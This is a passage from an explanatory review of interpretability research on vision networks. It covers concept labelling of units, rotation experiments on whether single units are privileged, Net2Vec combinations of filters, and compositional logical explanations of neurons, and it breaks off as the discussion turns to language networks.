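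In all four transformers, the concepts were mostly colours in the early layers and mostly objects, animals and other natural things in the late ones. A ResNet-50 tested for comparison showed the same pattern. The number of different concepts rose from below 100 in the early layers to about twice that in the late ones. Units in the early layers shared labels more often, and 19 units in the first layer of the supervised transformer had the label "green". Fine-tuning on bird species or blood cells generally reduced the number of concepts in the late layers.

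The two self-supervised transformers, MAE and DINOv2, differed. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, tended to have the fewest concepts, and almost half of its labelled units in the middle layers matched textures and materials. This resembles the self-supervised AlexNets of 2017. The number of concepts in DINOv2 rose sharply in its last layer, and its labels fitted slightly better than those of the other three networks.

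Dorszewski and colleagues kept the labels that scored above the average for their own layer, so every transformer layer ended up with roughly 310 to 330 labelled units out of 768. These counts therefore can't show which transformer has the largest number of interpretable units. The researchers note that DINOv2 would have had more concepts than the others if they had used one fixed cut-off for all layers.

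Studies with masks have also covered newer architectures. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found that most interpretable units in both ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, were object or scene detectors. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applied network dissection to ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, repeating the labelling on resampled probe images. The labels were most stable for the transformer and most diverse for ConvNeXt.

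Interpretability has not risen with each new architecture. *SemanticLens* found that transformers usually scored lower than convolutional networks, and that smaller, less accurate convolutional networks usually scored lower than larger, more accurate ones. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), a human study of nine networks, found that neither larger models nor more training data improved interpretability.

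Part of the transformers' low score may come from poor labels. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose labels for a unit, generates pictures of each proposal and keeps the label whose pictures activate the unit most. The paper compares these labels with CLIP-Dissect's on 100 units per network, using AUC. This measures how reliably a unit responds more to generated pictures of its label than to other images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

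| Network | CLIP-Dissect labels (AUC) | LINE labels (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Vision transformer, trained on ImageNet | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| DINOv3, self-supervised transformer | 0.76 | 0.94 |

With the older labels, the transformers are well behind ResNet-50, but the newer labels nearly close the gap. Zaigrajew and colleagues also used a second measure, the average difference in activation between the two sets of images. With their own labels, this difference was 5.28 for ResNet-50 but only 2.12 and 2.05 for the transformers. The transformers' units therefore respond to their labelled concepts almost as reliably as ResNet-50's, but less strongly.

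## Rotation experiments: are single units special?

Labelling units individually only makes sense if single units are the right things to label. A layer with 256 units produces 256 numbers at each position, and any weighted sum of those numbers could serve as a new "unit". If these weighted sums matched concepts as often as the real units do, a unit's label would reveal little about how the network organises what it has learned.

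### The claim about random mixtures

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued that mixtures of units are just as meaningful as single units. They used AlexNet and a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and looked for the images that most strongly activated single units and randomly weighted mixtures. In both networks, the top images for a random mixture had as much in common with each other as the top images for a unit. In the digit network, for example, one unit responded most strongly to digits with a round lower stroke, and one random mixture to digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning is in the layer's activations as a whole rather than in its single units.

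Szegedy and colleagues' evidence was a few rows of pictures, which they judged by eye. Digits are also an easy test, because almost any mixture that picks out 2s will produce a row of similar pictures. They acknowledged that looking at top images does not explain what happens on the rest of the data.

### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues tested the claim by counting unique detectors. They considered two explanations for why labelled units exist:

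1. Most directions match some concept, so units do too. A direction here means any weighted sum of the units.
2. Matches are unusual, and training produces units that line up with concepts.

To test whether single units are special, Bau and colleagues replaced all the units in a layer with mixtures of those units and dissected the mixtures as if they were units. If most directions match concepts, the labels should change but the number of unique detectors should stay about the same. If units are special, the number should fall.

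Suppose a layer has only two units, A and B, where A is active only on trees and B only on cars. Each image position can be plotted as a point, with A's value on one axis and B's on the other. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces A and B with two mixtures, (A + B)/√2 and (B − A)/√2.

| What the position shows | A | B | (A + B)/√2 | (B − A)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tree | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | −7.1 |
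| car | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum doesn't distinguish trees from cars. If trees and cars cover equal areas and the sum counts as active on all of both, its IoU is 0.5 for each concept, whereas A's IoU for "tree" is 1. The difference is still a good car detector, but it is no use as a tree detector because it is low on trees and dissection only considers high values.

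The real experiment used the 256 units in the conv5 layer of an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene. Bau and colleagues multiplied the layer's output, f(x), by a 256-by-256 orthogonal matrix, Q, drawn at random with every rotation equally likely. Such a matrix preserves all lengths and angles, so it can't squash the data or make two mixtures nearly identical. The squared weights in each mixture add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16. If the tree unit has a value of 10, it changes a typical mixture by only about 0.6, and the other 255 units can easily outweigh it.

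The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original, though some random mixtures of units still matched concepts.

Bau and colleagues also rotated the layer part of the way, using fractional powers of Q. Q⁰ leaves the units as they are, Q¹ is the full rotation, and Q^0.5 gives Q when applied twice. In the two-unit example, Q^0.5 would be a turn of 22.5 degrees, and the first mixture would be 9.2 on trees and 3.8 on cars. With a threshold between those values, it would still be a usable tree detector. In AlexNet, the number of unique detectors fell gradually as the rotation increased.

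Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on 365 kinds of scene and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors dropped in both, and it dropped further in the scene network, which had more to begin with.

They also compared the best unit for each of five concepts with the best random mixture. The unit usually scored higher on both IoU and the visual consistency of its top patches. For heads, however, the mixture's top patches looked highly consistent even though its IoU over the whole dataset was lower. This may explain why Szegedy and colleagues, who looked only at top images, saw no difference between units and mixtures.

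### The rotated network works just as well

Rotation doesn't remove any information. The transpose of an orthogonal matrix, Qᵀ, reverses the rotation, so a network can apply Qᵀ and continue as before. If g is the part of the network after the rotated layer, then

$$g(Q^{T}Qf(x)) = g(f(x))$$

In the two-unit example, subtracting the second mixture from the first and dividing by √2 recovers A. For a tree, this gives (7.1 + 7.1)/√2 = 10. The rotated network gives the same answer for every image, although its layer has far fewer labelled directions. Bau and colleagues conclude that a network can be highly accurate without having interpretable units.

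The equation assumes that the rest of the network already has Qᵀ. To find out whether a network could learn to use rotated activations without it, Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene and froze everything up to the last pooling step. They retrained the three later layers from scratch, once on the normal activations and once on randomly rotated ones.

| Network | Accuracy on scenes |
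|---|---|
| Before retraining | 50.3% |
| Later layers retrained, no rotation | 51.9% |
| Later layers retrained, rotated activations | 51.7% |

Rotation cost at most 0.2 percentage points, so the later layers don't need concepts to line up with single units.

### Why training may favour the unit axes

If a rotated layer works just as well, it is not obvious why training would align concepts with individual units. The usual explanation is the activation function, which is applied after the weighted sums in each layer. The most common one, ReLU, acts on each unit separately, replacing negative values with zero.

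Without an activation function, the choice of axes would be arbitrary. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the example of such a network with two layers of weights. The second layer can cancel any rotation of the first, so what a unit represents can change without affecting the output.

ReLU breaks this symmetry. Suppose A is 2 and B is −2 before ReLU. ReLU changes them to 2 and 0, and a 45-degree rotation then gives 1.4 and −1.4, which a later layer can rotate back. If the rotation comes first, the mixtures are 0 and −2.8. ReLU turns both into 0, and no later layer can recover the difference between A and B. *Relative Representations* (2024) describes which linear changes made before an activation function can still be undone after it. For ReLU and two other common functions, GELU and sigmoid, the only ones are reordering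 the units and rescaling them.

Brown and colleagues tested the effect in a small convolutional network that sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into ten categories with 92% accuracy. They rotated a layer's values before the activation function, froze the layer and retrained the later ones, then did the same to each following layer in turn. Accuracy fell about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained, though the first few layers were less sensitive. Zhou and colleagues saw almost no loss because they rotated the values after ReLU, where the next layer could undo the change.

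A network can depend on its unit axes without using them for human concepts, since every unit could still mix cats with cars. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, suggest a link between this dependence and interpretable units. If only one unit is positive for an image, that unit carries everything the layer passes on about the image. They therefore expected units that are often active alone to be easier to interpret. In their data, when a unit's activity rose and fell with the rest of the layer, the images that activated it most were less similar to one another. This correlation fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

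If the activation function is responsible, layers without one should behave differently. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* repeats the rotation experiment on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on two networks with no activation function at the dissected output, a modified ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt. It concludes that focusing on single units is justified only for layers with certain activation functions. This matters for transformers, whose layers pass information along a largely linear path called the residual stream. Brown and colleagues note that there is no obvious reason for single units to be special in this path, although other researchers have found unusually large activations that line up with its axes.

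### Do networks and brains share axes?

Brown and colleagues found little sign that separately trained networks develop matching units, as they might if training favours particular axes. They trained pairs of ResNet-20 networks from different random weights, reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible, and measured how well the matched units correlated. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed the correlation, which stayed well below 1. Except among the narrowest networks, trained pairs matched less well than untrained pairs. The match improved considerably when two networks shared a few frozen early layers, which suggests that much of the mismatch starts in those layers.

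*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) reached a more positive conclusion. Many popular ways of comparing networks ignore rotation, so they can't show whether single units match. Khosla and Williams developed a measure that depends on the axes and also works for networks of different sizes. A unit in one network can share its match among several units in the other, but every unit must count equally, because pairing each unit with its closest partner would make a very wide network look similar to almost everything. With this measure, they found that single units in the deep layers of artificial networks, and neurons in brains, matched better than chance. This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' result, since a match can be better than chance and still be poor.

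In the conference abstract *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report consistent axes across individual brains, across networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks. They also report practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring.

In another abstract from the same group, *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10, rewarding some for matching a layer of a reference network and others for avoiding a match. The networks rewarded for matching were more accurate whichever layer was used, and the gap was larger for deeper layers. However, the similarity measure depends both on a layer's axes and on what the layer encodes as a whole. Networks rewarded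 for avoiding a match may have lost useful information as well as the reference network's axes, so the gap can't be attributed to the axes alone.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that the constraints of a sufficiently hard task produce shared axes, so networks that perform well end up matching even at the level of single units. The theory concerns minimal solutions, so the rotated AlexNet isn't a counterexample. It performs as well as the original with different axes, but it includes an extra, unnecessary matrix multiplication.

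### Better rivals than random mixtures

The 80% drop is good evidence that units match concepts better than random directions do. It doesn't show that units are the best directions, because a random mixture of 256 units is a weak baseline. Suppose a network encodes "dog" as the sum of two units, each of which also responds to something else. Both units could pass the 0.04 cut-off for "dog", and a random rotation would spread the signal across all 256 mixtures. The number of detectors would then fall even though neither unit responds only to dogs. A stronger test would compare units with combinations trained to detect a named concept and with directions found from the activations.

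Klindt and colleagues looked for such directions without labels. They took a layer of 256 units near the start of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged each unit's activation map to get one value per image. They used K-means clustering, which groups images with similar activations, and treated the centre of each group as a direction. To score a direction, they took the five images that activated it most and measured how similar those images were, using a separate network designed to approximate human judgements of similarity.

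The clusters scored higher than the single units whether there were 128, 256 or 512 clusters. They also scored higher than the directions found by several standard methods, including a sparse autoencoder (a small network trained to rebuild the activations from a few active features at a time). The autoencoder's directions scored higher than the single units.

In a further test, a program chose which of two new images belonged with a direction's top images. It did better with clusters than with units, even when the images came from the middle of the activation range. The advantage was largest when the program compared colours and smallest when it compared object categories.

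Klindt and colleagues also added units together in pairs. Most sums were harder to interpret than the more interpretable unit in the pair, but a good fraction were easier. Pairing helped least for units with very similar top images. This suggests that some units can be understood well alone, while others are better understood in small groups. A random rotation of the whole layer can't reveal this difference.

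These results don't overturn the dissection experiment, because they come from an early layer and the score measures how similar the top images are rather than how well a direction outlines a concept. K-means also favours groups of similar images by design. Clusters beat units even in an untrained network, so learning alone can't explain the gap. Training did change the best predictor of the activations from colour to object category.

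Klindt and colleagues found the same advantage for clusters in recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, including one set with 449 recording sites and 1,379 images. It also appeared in brain scans of people looking at photographs, where clusters matched better than single measurements across people and across sessions. But each measurement in a brain scan already combines the activity of many neurons, so the scans can't show whether single neurons have a special role.

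## Learned combinations of filters

A harder test than random rotation is to compare the best single unit for a named concept with a weighted combination of units fitted to that concept. If the combination does much better, the layer probably spreads the concept over several units, which is called distributed encoding.

### More concepts than units

The simplest argument for distributed encoding is that there are more concepts than units. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units and Broden has 1,197 concepts, so most of the concepts can't each have a separate unit. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, argue more generally that a layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts in a complex scene. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) adds that if there are more independent concepts than units, a layer can't represent every concept by a direction at right angles to all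 the others.

Units can represent more concepts jointly than individually. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) gives the example of a computer storing a letter as eight bits. The code for "A" is 01000001, but neither of the 1s means "A", because "C" (01000011) has them too. Eight bits can jointly stand for 256 characters, rather than the eight they could represent if each bit stood for one character.

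The count shows only that some concepts must share units if the layer represents them all. Many of Broden's concepts may not be useful for a network's task, and the network could still dedicate single units to the most useful ones.

### How many units an object needs

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) found similarly mixed results in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*. They searched an AlexNet for "grandmother cells", a term from neuroscience for neurons that respond to one very specific thing, such as the face of one's grandmother. To count as a grandmother cell for cats, a unit had to respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else.

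The test measured each conv5 unit's highest value on each object, using objects from 20 classes marked with boxes in the Pascal photographs. Units came close to the definition for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most classes, when the cut-off was low enough to include a modest share of the class, even the best units also had values above it for many other objects.

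Agrawal and colleagues then counted how many units each class needed. They trained a linear classifier on all 256 units, ranked the units by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on just the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and so on. These are the numbers of units that reached 50% and 90% of the full classifier's performance for some of the classes:

| Class | Units for 50% | Units for 90% |
|---|---|---|
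| person | 1 | 15 |
| cat | 2 | 20 |
| car | 3 | 30 |
| bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| aeroplane | 15 | 40 |
| bird | 15 | 80 |
| cow | 15 | 100 |
| sofa | 25 | 100 |

Across all 20 classes, the median number of units needed was 10 to reach 50% of full performance and 40 to reach 90%. "Person" was the only class to reach at least half of full performance with one unit. These counts may be somewhat too high, since the top-ranked units aren't necessarily the best combination. For example, two units that carry the same information can both rank highly, although only one is needed.

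Agrawal and colleagues also listed the 50 most useful units for each class and found little overlap between the lists, though related classes shared more. Some overlap was unavoidable, because with 20 lists of 50 drawn from 256 units, the average unit appears on about four lists.

### How Net2Vec works

Fong and Vedaldi extended this kind of test from 20 object classes to nearly all of Broden. Their method, Net2Vec, learns one weight per unit for each concept and uses the weighted units to outline the concept in an image. They mainly tested an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Outlining required pixel masks, which 682 concepts had.

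As in network dissection, a unit counts as active where its value exceeds a threshold T_k that it passes at 0.5% of positions. Net2Vec adds up the weights of the units active at a position and passes the sum through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

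Here A_k(x) is the activation map of unit k, w_k is its weight for the concept, and the bracketed term is 1 where the unit is active and 0 elsewhere. The predicted mask consists of the places where M is above ½, which are the places where the weighted sum is positive. Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 for a fur unit, 1.5 for a snout unit and −3 for a wool unit:

| Active units | Weighted sum | M | Marked as dog? |
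|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.50 | no |
| fur | 2 | 0.88 | yes |
| fur and snout | 3.5 | 0.97 | yes |
| fur and wool | −1 | 0.27 | no |

A single unit is a special case of this formula. If one unit has a weight of 1 and all the others have a weight of 0 (a "one-hot" vector), M is 0.73 where that unit is active and 0.50 everywhere else, so the predicted mask is the same as the unit's mask. The best weights therefore can't do worse than the best unit on the training images, although training may not find them.

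To find the weights, Fong and Vedaldi start from images with a known concept mask, L, and adjust the weights to make this quantity as large as possible on average over the pixels:

$$\alpha \, M L + (1 - \alpha)(1 - M)(1 - L)$$

The first term rewards high values of M on the concept, and the second rewards low values elsewhere. The number α is 1 minus the average share of the image that the concept fills. For a concept that fills 5% of the image, α is 0.95, so a concept pixel counts 19 times as much as a background pixel. Without this correction, the weights could score well on small objects by marking nothing. Fong and Vedaldi call the measure a size-weighted cross-entropy, but their printed formula omits the logarithm of M that ordinary cross-entropy uses.

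They learned the weights on training images and measured IoU on validation images. They also chose the best single unit for each concept on the training images and scored it on the validation images. Their IoU scores aren't comparable with those from network dissection, because the sums include only images that contain the concept. If a dog unit is also active on pictures without dogs, that doesn't lower its score.

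A second task, classification, is only to predict whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. It covers 1,189 concepts, including scenes and textures. The classifier uses the average of each unit's activation map, without a threshold. Its validation set has equal numbers of images with and without the concept.

Fong and Vedaldi also varied the number of units, F. Like Agrawal and colleagues, they ranked the units by the absolute size of their weights, kept the top F, and learned new weights for those units alone.

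### Combinations against single units

On average, the learned weights clearly beat the best single unit on both tasks. For some colours, they scored up to four times as high. The table shows the percentage of concepts for which the learned weights did at least as well as the best unit.

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
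| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

The paper's text gives the share of exceptions as around 10%, but for segmentation it rises to 24.3% in conv5. Most of the exceptions seem to be failures of training. Some concepts had only 10 to 100 training images, so the weights fitted accidental details of those images. Of the 133 failures in conv5 classification, 103 had at most 20 training images showing the concept. Other concepts covered less than 1% of the image on average, which made training unstable, especially in the later layers, where the maps are coarse.

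Segmentation in conv5 was best with about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In classification, scenes came close to their best score with about 15 units, and most other categories levelled off by 50.

The segmentation figures may reflect the threshold as much as the encoding. A unit that is active at 0.5% of positions can cover only a twentieth of a colour that fills 10% of all pixels, so its IoU can't exceed about 0.05 however well it tracks the colour. A combination of 128 such units can cover up to 64% of positions. The limit on single units would make colours need more units than objects, and objects more than parts, even if single units tracked them all equally well. It doesn't explain the low figure for materials, whose scores fell when Fong and Vedaldi added more units. They suspect that more weights made training less stable. The classification results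 are better evidence for distributed encoding because they don't depend on the threshold.

In Net2Vec, combining units raised the scores of self-supervised AlexNets by a factor of 5 to 6, compared with 2 to 4 for supervised networks. The self-supervised networks of that period had few object detectors, and this result suggests that they represented some of the concepts that lacked a detector, but spread them over more units.

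### Images that a unit misses

IoU over a whole set of images can hide how often a unit misses its concept. Suppose a dog covers 900 pixels in one photograph, and a unit is active on 450 of them. In nine other photographs, a dog covers only 10 pixels and the unit is inactive. The combined IoU is 450/990, or 0.45, although the unit responded to the dog in only one of the ten photographs.

Fong and Vedaldi therefore also calculated IoU separately for each image. For "dog" and "train", the best single unit scored 0 on many images that contained the concept, often because its activation never reached the threshold. This happened partly because the threshold was so high.

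They also proposed a stricter way of displaying results. They sorted the images with a non-zero IoU and showed one from each tenth of the range, instead of showing the images where a method works best. For dogs and airplanes, the masks from learned weights were mostly informative even near the bottom of the range, while the single unit's masks made sense only nearer the top.

### Units that serve several concepts

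The same unit was often the best match for several concepts. In conv5, for example, unit 66 seemed to respond to the torsos of farm animals and helped outline sheep, horses and cows. In conv1, about 15% of units were the best match for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, while many units in the later layers were not the best match for any concept.

This is weaker evidence of sharing than it sounds. Every concept gets a "best" unit, even if no unit matches it well, so with 682 concepts and 64 conv1 units, each unit is the best one for 10.7 concepts on average. Unit 66 could also have a single meaning, "animal torso", that is useful for several of Broden's labels.

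### Arithmetic with concepts

The weights for a concept form a vector, with one number per unit, that can be compared with the vectors for other concepts. Fong and Vedaldi scaled every vector to length 1 and measured the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With the segmentation weights, the closest concepts to "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73). With the classification weights, they were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). This makes sense because cats and dogs have similar outlines, and a muzzle is a good sign that a picture contains a dog.

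Adding and subtracting vectors also gave sensible results:

| Calculation | Closest concepts (similarity) |
|---|---|
| grass + blue − green | sky (0.17), patio (0.10) |
| grass − green | earth (0.22), path (0.21) |
| tree − wood | plant (0.36), flower (0.29) |
| person − torso | foot (0.12), hand (0.10) |

The similarities are low. Among 682 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions, the closest to any given vector would typically have a similarity of about 0.2. The evidence is therefore that "sky" ranked first, rather than how similar it was. Four selected examples also can't show how often the arithmetic works. Still, the arithmetic fits a more general theory. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) argues that networks encode features linearly, so that the representation of a composite concept is the sum of its components' representations.

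### Does a better combination prove distributed encoding?

A fitted combination has an advantage over a single unit because fitting allows more freedom than selection. In a layer of 256 units, choosing the best unit means picking one of 256 options, while Net2Vec adjusts 256 weights. Scoring on separate images guards against weights that merely memorise the training set, but the fitting can still build a detector for one concept from units that detect others. If a layer had units for fur, snouts and paws, a combination could detect dogs well even if nothing in the network represented "dog" as a concept.

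The comparison also can't settle the question raised by the rotation experiments. In the classification task, weights on all the units would work just as well on a rotated layer, because the weights can be rotated to match. Success with the full layer therefore shows that the layer contains the information, regardless of the axes. The number of units needed is more informative because it depends on the axes. If 15 units nearly match the whole layer, the concept is neither in a single unit nor spread evenly over all of them.

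A classifier may also extract from a layer information that the network doesn't use. For example, the activations might indicate whether a photograph was taken indoors, even if the later layers are unaffected by the difference. Neither Fong and Vedaldi's tests nor a single unit's IoU can rule this out.

Fong and Vedaldi see the two views as compatible, because units that match a concept well alone also tend to get large weights in the combination. They set negative weights to zero and compared each unit's weight for a concept with the unit's own IoU for that concept. The correlation was statistically significant for 47% of concepts in conv1 and 82% in conv5. With 256 units, however, a correlation of only about 0.16 is significant at their 1% level, so many of these relationships could be weak. Still, dissection seems to identify some, but not all, of the units that matter most to the combination.

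Since then, much of the research has turned to directions found without concept labels, such as the features of sparse autoencoders. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares randomly chosen units with randomly chosen features of this kind. For each unit or feature, GPT-5.4 rated how clearly four generated images shared a concept. Different ways of finding or generating images for the same unit often gave mixed or texture-like results, and the paper concludes that the features are better to study. It calls the evidence that units mix several factors suggestive, which seems right, since a poor set of images may also come from a flaw in the image generator.

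### One vector per image

Net2Vec has a single vector for each concept, which may average away differences between, say, nearby and distant cars. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, used almost the same training measure but learned a separate vector for every image, then looked for clusters among the vectors. They studied six networks, including convolutional networks and transformers.

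In the two object detection networks, the vectors for "car" formed clusters for nearby, mid-distance and distant cars. In the four image classifiers, only the nearby and mid-distance clusters appeared, possibly because ImageNet photographs tend to show objects close up. The vectors for cars, trucks and buses overlapped. Some of the overlap came from the data, because annotators had given the same region two different labels and "truck" covered everything from vans to semi-trailers.

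Mikriukov and colleagues compared their vectors with single units, with Net2Vec restricted to 16 units, and with full Net2Vec. Single units gave the worst masks. The average vector for a whole concept did about as well as the 16-unit version but worse than full Net2Vec. The best-matching cluster average matched or slightly outperformed full Net2Vec, which supports the idea that some concepts have several distinct encodings. But the test put single units at a disadvantage, because it counted any positive activation as active instead of only the top 0.5%.

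The vectors for individual images scored highest, but they had an even greater advantage than Net2Vec did, because each was tested on the image it was fitted to. A layer like AlexNet's conv5 has more units (256) than positions (169), so some set of weights can usually reproduce almost any coarse mask on one image. The clusters are more informative than these scores, because the fitting does not force similar images to have similar vectors.

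### Describing a unit as a sum of concepts

Net2Vec describes a concept as a weighted sum of units. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) instead describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts. The description of one unit in the last block of a ResNet-50 begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The unit responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A label based only on the top images would leave out the dog-like animals.

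Those lower activations affect the network's performance. Oikarinen and Weng set each unit of the ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how much the network's loss and accuracy changed on each ImageNet validation image. Of the 50,000 images, the 100 that activated a unit most accounted for 1.5% of its total effect on average, and the top 10% accounted for 31%.

To describe a unit, they first estimate how likely each concept is to appear in each image, using either human labels or SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. They then search for at most ten concepts whose weighted probabilities best predict the unit's average activation. They test the description by having a different SigLIP model use it alone to predict the unit's activation on new images. The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and real activations.

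| Description | ResNet-50, trained on objects | ResNet-18, trained on scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Network dissection label | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| CLIP-Dissect label | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Weighted sum, human labels | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Weighted sum, SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The weighted sums do better, but they can use up to ten concepts where the other methods use one label. The test also doesn't measure where in the image a unit is active, which network dissection is meant to match. A SigLIP model might give higher scores to descriptions made by another SigLIP model, although the weighted sums kept their advantage when Oikarinen and Weng used a model from a different family for the test.

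Even the best descriptions leave most of a unit's behaviour unexplained. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in activation. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's loss. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always using the unit's average activation. The weighted sums from SigLIP scored 0.07, and network dissection's labels scored 0.02.

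Concepts can also be joined by logic, as in "cat OR dog". Oikarinen and Weng prefer sums because they are faster to find and can follow a unit's full range of activation. A logical formula is either true or false, so it needs a threshold.

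## Explaining a unit with a logical formula

The single concept that overlaps best with a unit's activity can still describe the unit badly. Network dissection labels unit 106 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for a logical formula instead and found that "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court" scores 0.12. A formula of ten concepts scores 0.17. It adds baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts, among others, and excludes football fields and railings. The unit apparently responds to sports fields in general.

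A formula can describe such a unit even if the probe dataset has no mask for "sports field", because the formula combines masks the dataset does have.

### How the search works

Mu and Andreas define a formula as either a single concept from the probe dataset or an expression built from other formulas using AND, OR or NOT. A formula is true or false at each pixel, so it has a mask and an IoU just as a single concept does. For example, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" is true at every pixel labelled as water or river, except the blue ones. The length of a formula is the number of concepts in it, so this one has length 3. With a maximum length of 1, the method is the same as network dissection.

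With about 1,200 concepts and three ways to add the next one (OR, AND, AND NOT), there are roughly 15 billion formulas of length 3, too many to score them all, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. They score all the single concepts and keep the ten with the highest IoU. They extend each of those ten with every concept in all three ways, which gives over 30,000 new formulas, and again keep the best ten. They repeat this up to a maximum formula length.

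Here is a search on eight pixels with three concepts. To keep it short, it retains two formulas per round instead of ten.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | x | x | x | x | | | | |
| river | x | x | x | | | x | | |
| water | | | | x | x | | | |
| blue | | | | | x | x | x | x |

In round 1, "river" shares three pixels with the unit out of five in the union, so it scores 0.60. "Water" scores 1/5, or 0.20, and "blue" scores 0. The search keeps "river" and "water" and extends both. These are the five best results of round 2:

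| Formula | True at pixels | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| river AND NOT blue | 1, 2, 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| river OR water | 1 to 6 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| river AND NOT water | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| river OR blue | 1, 2, 3, 5 to 8 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| water AND NOT blue | 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The search keeps the top two formulas. In round 3, the best extension of "river AND NOT blue" is "(river AND NOT blue) OR water", which is true at pixels 1 to 5 and scores 0.80. But "(river OR water) AND NOT blue" is true at exactly the four active pixels and scores 1. It extends "river OR water", which came second in round 2, so a search that kept only one formula per round would have missed it. Keeping ten makes such misses rarer but can't rule them out.

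### Meaningful and polysemantic units

Mu and Andreas ran the search on all 512 units of the layer that contains unit 106. The network had learned to classify scenes from the Places photographs. Their concepts were the 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours that Broden takes from the ADE photographs. They kept the usual threshold of 0.5% of positions. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 at length 1 to 0.099 at length 10, and longer formulas added little.

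They then picked 128 units at random and judged by eye whether the concepts in each unit's formula belonged together. In 88 units (69%) they found a meaningful combination. The other 40 (31%) were polysemantic, which means that they responded to at least some unrelated concepts. The 88 meaningful units divide as follows:

| What the formula describes | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Things with related names | 50 | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field |
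| Things with unrelated names that look alike | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |

Cradles, buses and fire escapes all have vertical rails, though they otherwise seem unrelated. Broden has no concept for vertical rails, so the formula lists things that have them, and a human reader has to notice what they share. A richer vocabulary might include the missing concept. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) builds formulas from masks for any concept a user names.

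Whether a unit counts as polysemantic therefore depends partly on the viewer. Someone who didn't notice the rails would have called the cradle unit polysemantic. Conversely, Mu and Andreas classify unit 21, with the formula "bookcase OR fire station OR book", as polysemantic. Its longer formula adds video stores and garage doors, and another viewer might see rows of rectangular panels in all of these. The 31% is a reasonable but imprecise estimate.

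A longer formula can also be harder to understand than a single word. Network dissection labels unit 32 "red", with an IoU of 0.045, and Mu and Andreas agree that it responds to red things. The best formula their search found at length 3, "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring", has a higher IoU of 0.058, but it replaces a good description with a list of places that are often partly red.

### Units in a language network

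The same method works on text. Mu and Andreas applied it to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

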